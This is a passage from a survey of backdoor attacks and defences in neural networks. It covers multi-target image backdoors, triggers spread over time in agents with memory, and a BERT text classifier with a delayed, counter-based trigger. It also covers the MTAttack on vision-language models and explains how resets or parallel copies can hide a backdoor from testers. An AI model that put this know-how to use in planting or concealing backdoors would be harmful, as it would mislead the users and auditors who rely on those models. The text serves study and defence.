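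Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, studied backdoors between the fixed-target and all-to-all cases. An All-to-X backdoor divides the classes into $X$ groups and gives each group its own target. The target is fixed if $X = 1$, and the backdoor is all-to-all if $X$ is the number of classes. The attacker supplies poisoned data but does not control training.

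More targets made the backdoor harder to plant, especially when there were few poisoned images. With the smallest number of poisoned images tested on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 87.8% for a fixed target, 50.7% for five targets and 43.8% for ten. The trigger was always the same small square, and the mappings from classes to targets were random or followed the usual next-class rule.

Wang and colleagues argued that poor mappings were partly to blame. A model learns to group cats with dogs more easily than dogs with trucks. It also learns to label a cat as a truck more easily than as a bird, because cats and birds look more alike to the model. They therefore put similar classes in the same group and gave each group a target unlike its members. In tests with random mappings, the success rate correlated with the similarity of the classes in a group (0.51) and with the distance between a group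 and its target (0.42), though they describe the second correlation as not statistically significant.

This raised the average success rate on CIFAR-10 by 5.2, 9.2 and 5.8 percentage points over the simpler mappings for two, five and ten targets. The gains were larger on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gain was 25.8 points for ten targets but only 5.7 for a hundred, where each class is its own group and grouping can't help. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of a backdoor-free model's. On Tiny ImageNet, neither kind of mapping produced a working backdoor with the fewest poisoned images tested.

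The improved success rate comes with less control over which classes are paired. A mapping chosen because it is easy to learn is of little use to an attacker who wants a stop sign to be classified as a particular speed-limit sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could fix the required pairs first and let the method choose the rest, but they leave this for future work.

### Targets set by brightness, colour or a hidden picture

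In the One-to-N attack, which Mingfu Xue and coauthors published in 2020, the attacker chooses the target by changing the brightness of a small square in the corner of the image. Each brightness level leads to a different target.

In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) compared this attack with their own, in which each of $N$ targets has $M$ triggers and any one of them is enough. Each trigger is a grey copy of an ordinary picture from the target class. A neural network hides it in another image too faintly for people to notice. Both attacks had four targets in this comparison. ImageNet-10 is a set of ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

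| Dataset | Attack success, One-to-N | Attack success, M-to-N | Clean accuracy, One-to-N | Clean accuracy, M-to-N | Clean accuracy, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 99.7% | 90.8% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| GTSRB | 76.3% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| ImageNet-10 | 88.2% | 94.2% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 99.0% |

Hou and colleagues did not have the original One-to-N code and wrote their own version, so some of the difference may come from their implementation. Still, a model would plausibly confuse four brightness levels of one square more often than four different pictures.

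With a single trigger and a single target, Hou and colleagues' own method succeeded on 100% of MNIST images, 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 100% of GTSRB images. With ten triggers for each of five targets, fifty in all, the rates were 95.5%, 99.9% and 99.8%. Having more targets thus made little difference to the success rate on these datasets. Hou and colleagues put the loss of accuracy on clean images at around one percentage point, but it reached 2.4 points on ImageNet-10 with five targets and two triggers for each. The attacker needs access to the training data but doesn't need to know which model the victim will train.

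Colour is a third way to signal the target. A digital image has a red, a green and a blue layer, called channels. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) hid a short piece of data in one channel, and each channel had a different target. On CIFAR-10, the average success rates were 93.0% for red, 95.1% for green and 94.0% for blue. On ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, they were between 91.6% and 93.3%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on Tiny ImageNet. The attacker again acts by altering the training data, but is limited to three targets because there are only three channels.

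### Any target at the time of use

Doan and colleagues removed the limit on the number of targets. Their Marksman attack uses a generator that takes an image and a target label and slightly alters the image so that the classifier assigns it that label. The attacker controls the classifier's training and trains the generator alongside it.

For comparison, the Marksman paper extended three fixed-target attacks by giving every class its own trigger. The attacks used patches, reflections like those in a window, and slight warping of the image. With half of the training images poisoned, the patches succeeded on 99.0% of CIFAR-10 images, but clean accuracy was 5.8 percentage points lower than without a backdoor. With a tenth poisoned, clean accuracy was only 0.7 points lower, but the patches succeeded on just 48.7% of images. Marksman succeeded on 100% in both cases, and clean accuracy fell by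 0.7 points with half of the images poisoned and 0.5 points with a tenth. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 possible targets and a tenth of the images poisoned, Marksman succeeded on 99.9% of images and the patches on 0.3%.

These figures are averages over all targets, and success can vary widely between targets. On MNIST with a tenth of the images poisoned, the reflection attack had an average success rate of 34%, but it worked on 95.4% of images for one target and 0.6% for another. A defender who saw only the average might think the backdoor was unreliable for every label, and an attacker would overestimate its success on the weakest one.

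High averages can hide weak targets too, particularly when there are many classes. Suppose that 199 of 200 targets work every time and the last one works 80% of the time. The average is then

$$\frac{199 \times 100\% + 80\%}{200} = 99.9\%.$$

Doan and colleagues listed Marksman's success rate for each target on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The lowest rates were 99.7% and 99.9%, respectively, so on at least those two datasets the attack worked reliably for every target, not just on average.

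Doan and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to control the training of the victim's model. They trained a generator with one classifier, used it to poison data, and trained other classifiers on that data from scratch. The attack succeeded on at least 99.1% of images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, even when the new classifier had a different architecture. Hou and colleagues write that Marksman has limitations in transferring between architectures, but these results don't support that claim for the two architectures tested.

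### Switching to a different task

A backdoor can also make a model perform a different task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, assumed an attacker who can change only the code that measures the model's errors during training. The attacker knows roughly what the model is for, but the attack is called "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data or the finished model.

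In one experiment, a model read handwritten two-digit numbers and had 100 possible outputs. One trigger pattern made it add the two digits, and another made it multiply them. The attacker could therefore choose the operation, but the result depended on the number in the image, so 47 would produce 11 or 28. The model added correctly on 95.2% of triggered images and multiplied correctly on 95.5%. Its accuracy on clean images was 96.0%, compared with 95.8% without a backdoor. As in the all-to-all experiments, the model has to read the digits correctly before it can use them, so the backdoor works about as often as the model reads correctly.

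Another model counted the faces in a photograph. Changing a single pixel made it identify which of four particular people was in the picture, using the same outputs that normally stood for numbers of faces. It identified the person correctly 62% of the time, compared with 4% for the model without a backdoor, and its counting accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider 62% high because the model was not designed to identify people and had few pictures of the four.

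They also planted fixed-target backdoors in the same way. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, these worked on 99% of triggered images, and one version left clean accuracy unchanged at 65.3%. In a model that classified film reviews, mentioning a certain name led to a positive verdict in 98% of cases. Ordinary reviewers sometimes mention the name, so they can set off this backdoor without anyone tampering with a review.

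### What an attacker would get by chance

A success rate means little unless it is compared with chance. A model that picked one of $K$ labels at random would produce the attacker's label $1/K$ of the time, which is 50% for two labels, 10% for ten and 0.5% for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The patch attack's 0.3% success rate on Tiny ImageNet was therefore no better than guessing.

A model without a backdoor gives a better baseline than random guessing, because real models don't answer at random. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, such a model's answers matched the attacker's on 53% of the film reviews, 1% of the multiplications and 10% of the additions. The figure is higher for addition than for multiplication because the digits of a number below ten, such as 07, add up to the number itself. The backdoor therefore raised the match rate less for film reviews (from 53% to 98%)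 than for multiplication (from 1% to 95%), even though the final rate for film reviews was higher.

The success rate expected by chance is different again when a model responds to the trigger but mixes up the targets. With $N$ targets, choosing among them at random gives a success rate of $1/N$. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) observed such mix-ups in vision-language models, which take an image and a text and reply in text. Each target was a concept that the model had to mention when it described a triggered image. The attacker could add poisoned examples to the data used for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. The attacker also had access to the part of the model that processes images, which is often publicly available.

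The researchers first extended several fixed-target attacks by using a separate trigger for each concept. They used the model LLaVA-1.5-7b and photographs from Flickr-30K, a collection with captions. The last column of the table gives the share of triggered images for which the model mentioned one of the attacker's other concepts instead of the intended one.

| Attack | Success, 1 target | Success, 2 targets | Success, 4 targets | Wrong target, 4 targets |
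|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave pattern | 93.0% | 51.1% | 27.9% | 69.4% |
| Reflection | 97.9% | 68.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Blended image | 99.8% | 95.5% | 92.4% | 7.4% |
| MTAttack | 99.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 1.9% |

The wave pattern's success rates are close to 50% for two targets and 25% for four, as expected if the model chose among them at random. Yet with four targets, the model mentioned one of the attacker's concepts on about 97% of triggered images. It had learned to recognize triggered images, but not which concept belonged to which trigger. The attack's success rate is therefore 97% if any of the attacker's outputs counts as a success, and 28% if only the intended output counts.

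MTAttack avoids most of the confusion by choosing triggers that the image-processing part of the model represents very differently from one another. Its success rate was also at least 98% with another model, MiniGPT-v2, and with COCO, another set of captioned photographs. Descriptions of clean images did not consistently get worse. LLaVA's score on a common measure that compares descriptions with human-written captions fell from 71.2 with one target to 68.8 with four on Flickr-30K, but rose from 127.3 to 129.4 on COCO.

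### One trigger or a family of triggers

A single trigger can have many targets only if the image's true class determines the target. If the attacker can choose the target freely, the attack needs a different trigger for each target, because a plain classifier always gives the same output for the same image. These triggers may look almost the same, and papers sometimes describe them as a single trigger with many targets.

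| Design | What determines the target | Triggers | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-X | True class | One | Training data |
| Nguyen and Tran's all-to-all version | True class | One per image | Control of training |
| Salem and colleagues' random squares | Position | Many per target | Training data |
| One-to-N | Brightness | One per target, all the same shape | Training data |
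| Colour channels | Channel | One per target | Training data |
| M-to-N | Hidden picture | $M$ per target | Training data |
| Marksman | Generated change | One per image and target | Control of training, or training data once a generator exists |
| Adding or multiplying digits | Pattern and true class | One per operation | Part of the training code |
| MTAttack | Pattern | One per target | Fine-tuning data and the image-processing part |

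The One-to-N attack is the most likely to cause confusion, because people looking at the images would see one square in one place. But each brightness level is a separate signal to the model, and Wang and colleagues, in their study of All-to-X backdoors, describe One-to-N as essentially a combination of several fixed-target attacks. An All-to-X backdoor can't be split up this way, because its trigger is the same for every target.

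### A trigger in several parts

Several triggers can also share one target. In M-to-N, each of the $M$ triggers is enough on its own, whereas an N-to-One backdoor is supposed to need all $N$ parts together. Xue and colleagues built an N-to-One backdoor by hiding data in all three colour channels, and it succeeded on 90.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 89.5% of images from ten classes of Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively.

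With data in only one channel, the success rate was between 22.8% and 25.3%. A single part therefore had some effect, although a much weaker one than all three together. If it had none, the model would have given the target label to roughly a tenth of images from ten equally common classes, or to even fewer if the test excluded images already in the target class. Xue and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that a single part can't activate the backdoor.

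The three parts all arrive in one image and have no order, so a classifier without memory can check for them.

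## Experiments with triggers spread over time in networks that have memory

The parts of a trigger can also arrive at different times, and a network with memory can connect them. Most experiments with such networks use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward.

### A one-step trigger in a grid world

In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues trained an agent to cross a square grid without falling into randomly placed holes. The agent started at the bottom, and the user wanted it to reach the top right corner. At each step it received only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it, so it needed a memory of where it had been. The trigger was a coloured patch that appeared in this view for one step. After that, the attacker wanted the agent to go to the top left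 corner instead.

Yang and colleagues compared this agent with a clean one of the same design, using 1,000 trials for each kind of grid. On a 19-by-19 grid with 19 holes and no trigger, the backdoored agent reached the user's corner in 96.2% of trials and the clean agent in 99.5%. With the trigger, the backdoored agent reached the attacker's corner in 99.4% of trials. On a 7-by-7 grid with seven holes, the trigger worked in only 54.9% of trials, perhaps because the agent's memory had not settled by the time the patch appeared.

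The agent's network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 96 memory units in two layers. At each step $t$, a unit updates a stored value $c_t$, called the cell state, and passes on a value $h_t$, its part of the hidden state:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $g_t$ is a new value that the unit computes from the current observation and the previous hidden state. The three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value to keep, how much of the new one to add, and how much of the result to pass on. If a trigger pushes a large value into a cell and nothing is added afterwards, about 60% of that value is left after 50 steps when $f_t$ stays at 0.99, but only 0.5% when it stays at 0.9.

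### Brief, absent and lasting responses

To see how the trigger changed the agent's behaviour, Yang and colleagues recorded the cell and hidden states of both agents over 350 runs with the patch and 350 without it. Both agents had some units that reacted strongly for a few steps and then returned to normal, and others that hardly reacted at all. Only the backdoored agent had units whose values moved out of their normal range and stayed there long after the patch had gone.

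The researchers then changed the values in some of these units by hand. The agent still avoided the holes, but it switched from one corner to the other. The units therefore appear to store the agent's goal, and the lasting response is more than a side effect of the trigger.

Yang and colleagues propose, but do not test, a defense in which a defender watches for such values while the agent runs and resets them. The evidence comes mainly from one backdoored agent and one clean agent. The researchers also expect some clean agents to need lasting responses, for instance to make a long detour out of a dead end, so a lasting response alone doesn't prove that an agent has a backdoor.

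The backdoor also activated by accident. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's corner although no trigger patch had appeared. Its goal-storing values drifted out of their normal range between about steps 23 and 30. This happened in all 1,000 trials, but the empty grid was identical each time, so the trials amount to a single failure repeated. On a 27-by-27 grid with 27 holes, the agent reached the user's corner in 79.5% of trials, compared with 99.8% for the clean agent. Most of the accidental switches occurred in grids quite unlike those used in training, which suggests that unfamiliar surroundings are a useful test. An attacker could make accidents rarer, but the backdoor would then probably miss more real triggers.

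### An opponent's behaviour as the trigger

The grid-world attacker put the patch directly into the agent's view. An attacker usually can't edit a self-driving car's camera images, but can drive in front of the car. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger in four simulated two-player games, where humanoid or ant-like figures raced, blocked or wrestled each other. The opponent activated the backdoor by standing still for a while. The attacker was the developer who trained the victim's agent.

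Losing a game takes many steps, and the trigger may be gone after a few, so the victim's agent was an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier steps. Wang and colleagues note that its memory fades and lasts hundreds of steps at most, so they first trained a separate agent to lose as fast as possible. It lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. They then trained the victim's agent to imitate the losing agent after the trigger and a good player otherwise.

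| Game | Victim wins, no trigger | Victim wins, trigger | Ties, no trigger | Ties, trigger | Wins of an agent without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 51.0% |
| Race, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 0.7% | 69.3% | 47.4% |
| Blocking, humanoids | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0% | 0% | 49.5% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.1% | 10.9% | 42.2% | 54.7% | 35.5% |

The trigger reduced the victim's wins in every game, but it did not always make the opponent win. In the humanoid race, the victim lost 52.2% of games without the trigger and 20.8% with it, because most games with the trigger ended in a tie. The paper's statement that losses rose by 4 to 33 percentage points is therefore wrong for this game. In sumo, the backdoor also lowered the victim's win rate by about seven percentage points when no trigger was present.

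Longer triggers generally worked better. In the ant race, the victim won 40.9% of games after the shortest trigger tested and 5.0% after the longest. An opponent that stands still for longer should be easier to beat, so the drop is hard to explain without the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by retraining the victim on 1,000 ordinary games. The victim's win rate after the trigger rose by 6.8 to 15.2 points in three types of game and fell by 4.9 points in the humanoid race. Further retraining made almost no difference. Ordinary games seldom contain the trigger, so retraining on them does little to change how the network plays after the trigger appears.

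*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes a backdoor that any opponent can use if it knows the trigger actions. A small additional network chooses when to perform them by weighing the expected gain against the time the trigger takes, since a conspicuous trigger could reveal the attack.

### A pattern in a series of readings

A trigger can also consist of observations that each look ordinary. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated cloud service in which an agent assigned 1,000 computing jobs to ten virtual machines. The trigger was a set of relations between several consecutive readings, such as one reading being lower than the previous one by a certain amount. A customer could produce this pattern by sending a suitable series of jobs.

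The effect lasted for a chosen number of steps, then the agent returned to normal. As a Mealy machine, the agent needs enough state to compare recent readings and then count down the steps of the effect. Yu and colleagues kept both the trigger and the effect to ten steps or fewer in their main experiments, because an LSTM needs more units and longer training to retain information for longer.

They tested four such triggers at five workloads. On average, the backdoored agent achieved 97.8% of a clean agent's performance when there was no trigger, and its performance dropped after 97.5% of triggers. Any drop counted as a success, which is a looser standard than a classifier's attack success rate. The experiments covered one task and no defences.

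### Triggers spread over the frames of a video

A video classifier receives each clip as a single input, so a tester can try clips one by one in any order. To test an agent, the tester has to run it through whole episodes. If the software clears the agent's hidden state between episodes, a trigger in one episode can't affect the next.

In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, Li, Wang and colleagues made a trigger from faint waves that run through space and time. Each pixel changes only slightly, by an amount that differs from frame to frame. The attacker poisons the training data without knowing the network's design, and every triggered clip gets the same label.

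The researchers tested four networks on two human action datasets, UCF-101 and HMDB-51, and on a Greek sign language dataset. The attack success rate was 96.9% to 99.4% on UCF-101, 85.0% to 99.6% on HMDB-51, and at least 99.5% on sign language. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 7.6 percentage points, so the backdoor sometimes had a visible side effect.

Li and colleagues also ran detectors designed for images on one of the networks. Three of them use trigger inversion and flag a class if its anomaly score is above 2. The spread-out trigger scored 0.1, 1.6 and 0.2, so all three missed it. They detected nearly all of the five older triggers that the researchers had added to each frame separately, but one detector missed one of them, with a score of 1.9.

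A fourth detector, STRIP, disturbs each input and measures how the model's output changes. At a 15% false alarm rate, it caught 25.7% of clips with the spread-out trigger. Among older triggers, it caught more than 93% of clips with the three most conspicuous but only about 25% with the two faintest. STRIP's failure therefore seems to have more to do with the trigger's faintness than with its spread over time.

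The trigger did not have to match the one used in training exactly. When Li and colleagues added it to 32 frames and then removed half of those frames, it still worked on 96.4% of clips. Waves of other frequencies could also activate the backdoor, which Li and colleagues call "collateral damage".

### Whether the trigger has to persist

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) compared a trigger that appeared in every frame with one that might appear in only some. They attacked a video world model, a network that predicts what a car's camera will record next. It received four frames and predicted the next four, and a second network, the planner, used the world model's internal representation of the future to plan the car's path. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow. The researchers poisoned only the world model's training data, not the planner's, and the backdoored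 model predicted an empty road in place of the rider.

| Test | Rider missing from prediction | Planner fails to slow or stop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, rider in all four frames | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Backdoor, partial exposure allowed | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |
| No backdoor, rider in all four frames | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| No backdoor, partial exposure allowed | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.7% |

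Shuai and colleagues conclude that a persistent trigger activates the backdoor more reliably. But the model without a backdoor also missed the rider more often when the rider was in all four frames. Subtracting that model's errors leaves a backdoor effect of 73.7 percentage points for the persistent trigger and 67.1 for the other test, a difference of only 6.6 points. Persistence seems to help, but the backdoor doesn't require it. The comparison concerns how long the rider is visible, not the order of events.

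Similar objects also had some effect. The rider disappeared in 92.5% of cases, compared with 34.2% for a rider in blue and 39.9% for a yellow bicycle. The study used one driving system and one trigger, and it measured planned paths on recorded video, so its results are not direct evidence about collisions on the road.

### Searching for the trigger in a simulator

A defender who suspects an agent could try out opponents' actions until it fails, but the number of possible sequences is enormous. PolicyCleanse, a method from 2023, trains another agent to find sequences that make the suspect perform badly. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replace this training with tree search, a planning technique also used in programs that play board games. Each path through the tree is a sequence of opponent actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, and the search looks for the path that does the suspect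 the most harm:

$$\max_{a_1,\ldots,a_T} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} (-r_t)\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the suspect's reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, can make later steps count less. The search tries each sequence in a simulator and spends more time on variations of sequences that have already done damage. It doesn't need access to the suspect's weights.

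Chen and colleagues tested ten backdoored agents in each setting: the ant and humanoid races from BackdooRL, and a simulated mobile phone network in which signals from a malicious device were the trigger. They repeated the search from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes each. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one working trigger.

| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
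|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Race, humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Random search did about as well as PolicyCleanse in the ant race, so this setting is a weak test of a detector. Tree search's advantage was clearest against backdoors that seldom responded to their triggers, but it still missed about a quarter of them.

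A sequence that makes an agent fail may not be a planted trigger, as with the "ghost" backdoors of image classifiers. Chen and colleagues ran the same search on agents without backdoors and found no sequence that met their criteria. The sequences they found in backdoored agents resembled the true triggers more closely than ordinary behaviour did.

The defender can then use the results during play. If the opponent's action is close to a known trigger, the software simulates several possible replies and chooses the best. In the humanoid race, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. An agent without a backdoor won 47.0%, so part of the gain probably comes from better planning rather than from blocking the backdoor. In the ant race, the win rate was higher with PolicyCleanse (40.3%) than with this method (31.3%). Each corrected action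 in these races took about 2,000 simulated steps.

The method needs a reasonably accurate simulator and can miss rare triggers. It also scores only the steps it simulates, so it would not count harm that begins later.

### Watching the agent's behaviour

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look for unusual behaviour instead of the trigger. At each step $t$, the agent gives every possible action $k$ a probability $p_{t,k}$. The method compares this with the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ from clean runs:

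$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a clean agent's probability of moving left averages 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a probability of 35% is three standard deviations above average and adds about 4.5 to the score. After several high scores in a row, the software starts replacing some of the agent's actions with ones typical of clean runs.

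In an Atari game, the backdoored agents' scores were more spread out than a clean agent's, but in sumo they were more concentrated. For competitive games, Yu and colleagues therefore added a measure of how abruptly the distribution of scores changes. With this measure, the chance that a triggered game would look more suspicious than a clean one rose from 80–84% to 96–98% in three of the BackdooRL games. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method detected 88% to 92% of triggered games. Yu and colleagues argue that backdoored agents behave differently even before a trigger appears, but these figures are for detecting a backdoor that is already active.

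The corrections also restored most of the lost performance. With the trigger present, the victim's win rate rose from 18.3% to 47.8% in the blocking game, from 15.9% to 36.6% in sumo, and from 18.8% to 49.7% in the ant race. SHINE, an earlier method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, reached 47.2%, 35.8% and 45.2%. These results are close enough to cast doubt on the paper's claim that SHINE handles such triggers poorly. However, BehaviorGuard was much faster in a comparison on Atari games, taking 35 minutes in total while SHINE took almost seven hours.

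Yu and colleagues also tried an Atari trigger that moved around the screen over four consecutive steps, and the harmful actions started afterwards. BehaviorGuard recovered 98% of the lost performance, and SHINE recovered 88%. BehaviorGuard needs a record of clean behaviour, which may go out of date when the opponents or the agent change. The researchers have not tested it against attackers who deliberately keep the agent's action probabilities close to normal. They also assume in their threat model that the backdoor acts as soon as its trigger is complete, so the results don't cover long delays.

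### What applies to image and text classifiers

The grid-world experiment shows that if a network's architecture already has memory, training alone can make it respond to a one-step trigger long after the trigger has disappeared. A plain image classifier has no hidden state to carry from one input to the next, so it can't respond this way, and a monitor that looks for such a response would be no use. A recurrent text classifier does have hidden state, and Yang and colleagues expect similar backdoors in text, audio and video. But if the classifier starts each text with an empty state, the trigger has to appear in the text being classified, much as a video trigger has to appear within one clip.

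The defences may be harder to transfer than the attacks. A game gives a reward at many steps, so a defender searching for the trigger can detect that a sequence is starting to do harm before finding the whole trigger. With a classifier that outputs only a label, the defender sees no effect until the label changes. In Atari games with image triggers, Chen and colleagues instead covered one region of the screen at a time and checked whether the agent's action changed. This method would be easier to adapt to an image classifier, but it requires some images that already contain the trigger.

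The grid-world researchers could examine 96 memory units individually, which is not practical in a large language model, and such a model might not store a trigger in a few easily recognised values. The detection rates also depend on simulators that can replay the same situation many times. They are evidence that searching over sequences can work, but they don't show how often it would find a backdoor in a deployed image or text system.

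## Experiments with classifiers that are given a memory by added code

One group of researchers added memory to plain classifiers, which have none, by changing the software library that runs the model. Another group added it in the model's definition, the file that lists the model's layers and the calculations in each.

### A sequence of ordinary images

Most applications run neural networks through a deep learning framework, a library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. Every image and answer passes through the framework's functions, so anyone who alters those functions can record past images and change a later answer. Wang and colleagues took over built-in functions to create their framework trojan, which is triggered by a particular sequence of clean images.

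The attacker in this scenario is a company that hosts other people's models. The trojan works with any model, so the host doesn't have to adapt it for each customer. Several trojans can run at once without affecting one another, and the host can change what each one does at any time. In tests with several frameworks and datasets, the attack success rate was as high as 100%, with little loss of accuracy.

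Such a high rate is not surprising, because ordinary program code can check for a known series of images very reliably. A dishonest host could also falsify answers without any trigger, but the sequence helps conceal the trojan. A customer who tests the hosted model sees correct answers, and the person who activates the trojan never has to send an odd-looking picture. Wang and colleagues report that existing defences failed. Defences that look for a pattern in a single image cannot detect this trigger, because it is a series of images.

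### A text classifier that counts its triggers

Ding and colleagues added their memory to BERT, a widely used text model from Google. The added module checks each text for a combination of rare words and counts the texts that contain it. During a quiet phase, the module hides those words from the rest of the network, which classifies the text normally. When the count reaches a threshold, the active phase begins, and the module overrides the network's own answer by pushing the output strongly towards the attacker's label.

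They tested this on four benchmarks. SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the other three concern toxic language.

| Benchmark | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, delayed backdoor | Attack success, whole test | Attack success, after activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 96.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| SST-2 | 92.5% | 91.9% | 93.7% | 98.7% |
| OffensEval | 85.2% | 84.6% | 89.3% | 99.8% |
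| Twitter | 95.1% | 94.2% | 99.0% | 100% |

The claim in the paper's abstract that clean accuracy was above 94% is true of only two benchmarks. A more informative measure is the loss in accuracy compared with a model without a backdoor, which was small, at 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

The success rate after activation is high because the module is designed to override the network, so it is weak evidence about what a network can learn. The rate stayed at 99.2% when the researchers removed a tenth of the network's neurons. They conclude that the backdoor does not sit in a few easily removed connections, but a simpler explanation is that the counter and the override are not in the neurons at all.

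Ding and colleagues also argue that a delay would let attackers use everyday words as triggers. With an ordinary backdoor, a common trigger word would ruin the model's accuracy immediately, and the user would reject the model. The researchers tested only rare words, because the usual measures do not work when most clean texts contain the trigger. Even if the idea works, ordinary texts would also get wrong answers once the active phase begins, and users would probably notice.

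### Why one success rate is not enough

Suppose a backdoor does nothing for the first 100 triggered inputs and then succeeds on 99 of the next 100. Its average success rate is

$$\frac{0 + 99}{200} = 49.5\%.$$

An ordinary backdoor that works about half the time would have the same average, although the two behave very differently. The average also depends on when the test stops.

| Triggered inputs in the test | Successes | Average success rate | Success rate after activation |
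|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | No data |
| 200 | 99 | 49.5% | 99% |
| 1,100 | 990 | 90% | 99% |

Ding and colleagues therefore report both the usual attack success rate over the whole test and the delayed attack success rate, which counts only triggered inputs that arrive after activation.

The gap between the two rates gives a rough estimate of how much of the test took place before the backdoor activated. If no attack succeeded before activation, this period covered about 1% of the triggered texts on Twitter and 11% on OffensEval. The threshold was the same on all four benchmarks, but the number of triggered texts varied. Testing with more triggered texts would have raised the overall rate without any change to the backdoor.

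Some runs had too few triggered texts to reach the threshold, and the paper lists their delayed success rate as 0%. The rate is undefined for these runs, because no triggered text arrived after activation. A reader could take the 0% to mean that the backdoor activated and failed.

The abstract also compares the delayed backdoor's success rate after activation, about 99%, with an average below 95% for older attacks. This fairly compares how reliable each attack is once active. Over the whole test, however, at least two of the three older attacks did better than the delayed one on every benchmark except SST-2.

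Neither measure shows how often the backdoor succeeds during the quiet phase. A separate test tracked its success rate over time. There were almost no successes for most of the quiet phase, a few shortly before the threshold, and then a sharp rise to nearly 100%. Those early successes give a defender a chance to discover the backdoor before it becomes fully active.

### How a reset can hide the active phase

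In the prototype, reloading the model resets the count to zero. Suppose a tester knows the trigger for the backdoor in the example above and sends 10,000 triggered inputs in one continuous run. The first 100 have no effect, and about 9,800 of the rest succeed. If the tester reloads the model before each input, none of the 10,000 succeeds, because each is the first input the model has seen since the reload.

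Reloading is normally good practice because it keeps one test from affecting the next. Running tests in parallel can also isolate them. If the tester divides the 10,000 inputs equally among 200 copies of the model, each copy receives only 50, which is too few to activate the backdoor.

Ding and colleagues use a probability argument to claim that brute-force testing would fail, assuming that each test has the same small, independent chance of revealing the backdoor. But the tests are not independent, because each triggered test raises the count. A tester who keeps sending the trigger to one running copy will eventually reach the active phase. The hard part is finding the trigger and sending it often enough.

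Resets and parallel copies also hinder the attacker. A busy service may run many copies of a model and restart them often, so each copy's count grows slowly and may never reach the threshold. The paper describes a financial chatbot that gives sound advice for months and then recommends a fraudulent stock on a day the attacker has chosen. But users' questions drive the count, so the attacker could choose the day only by predicting or controlling the traffic.

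Sending the same input twice is a simple check for memory, because a plain classifier should give the same answer both times. However, randomness can also make the answers differ. In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons and normally runs only during training. They trained the model to output the target whenever certain neurons were off, and left dropout on after training. Any clean image could then produce the target, but only occasionally.

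On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 46% of images after 500 queries per image and on 92% after 2,500. A single hit among an image's queries counted as a success, so 92% corresponds to roughly one hit per thousand queries. Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker who fixes the random number generator's starting value and counts the queries can predict when the next hit will come. The generator's internal state then serves as the memory. Dropout is usually switched off for predictions, which prevents this backdoor from activating.

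### Older examples from computer chips

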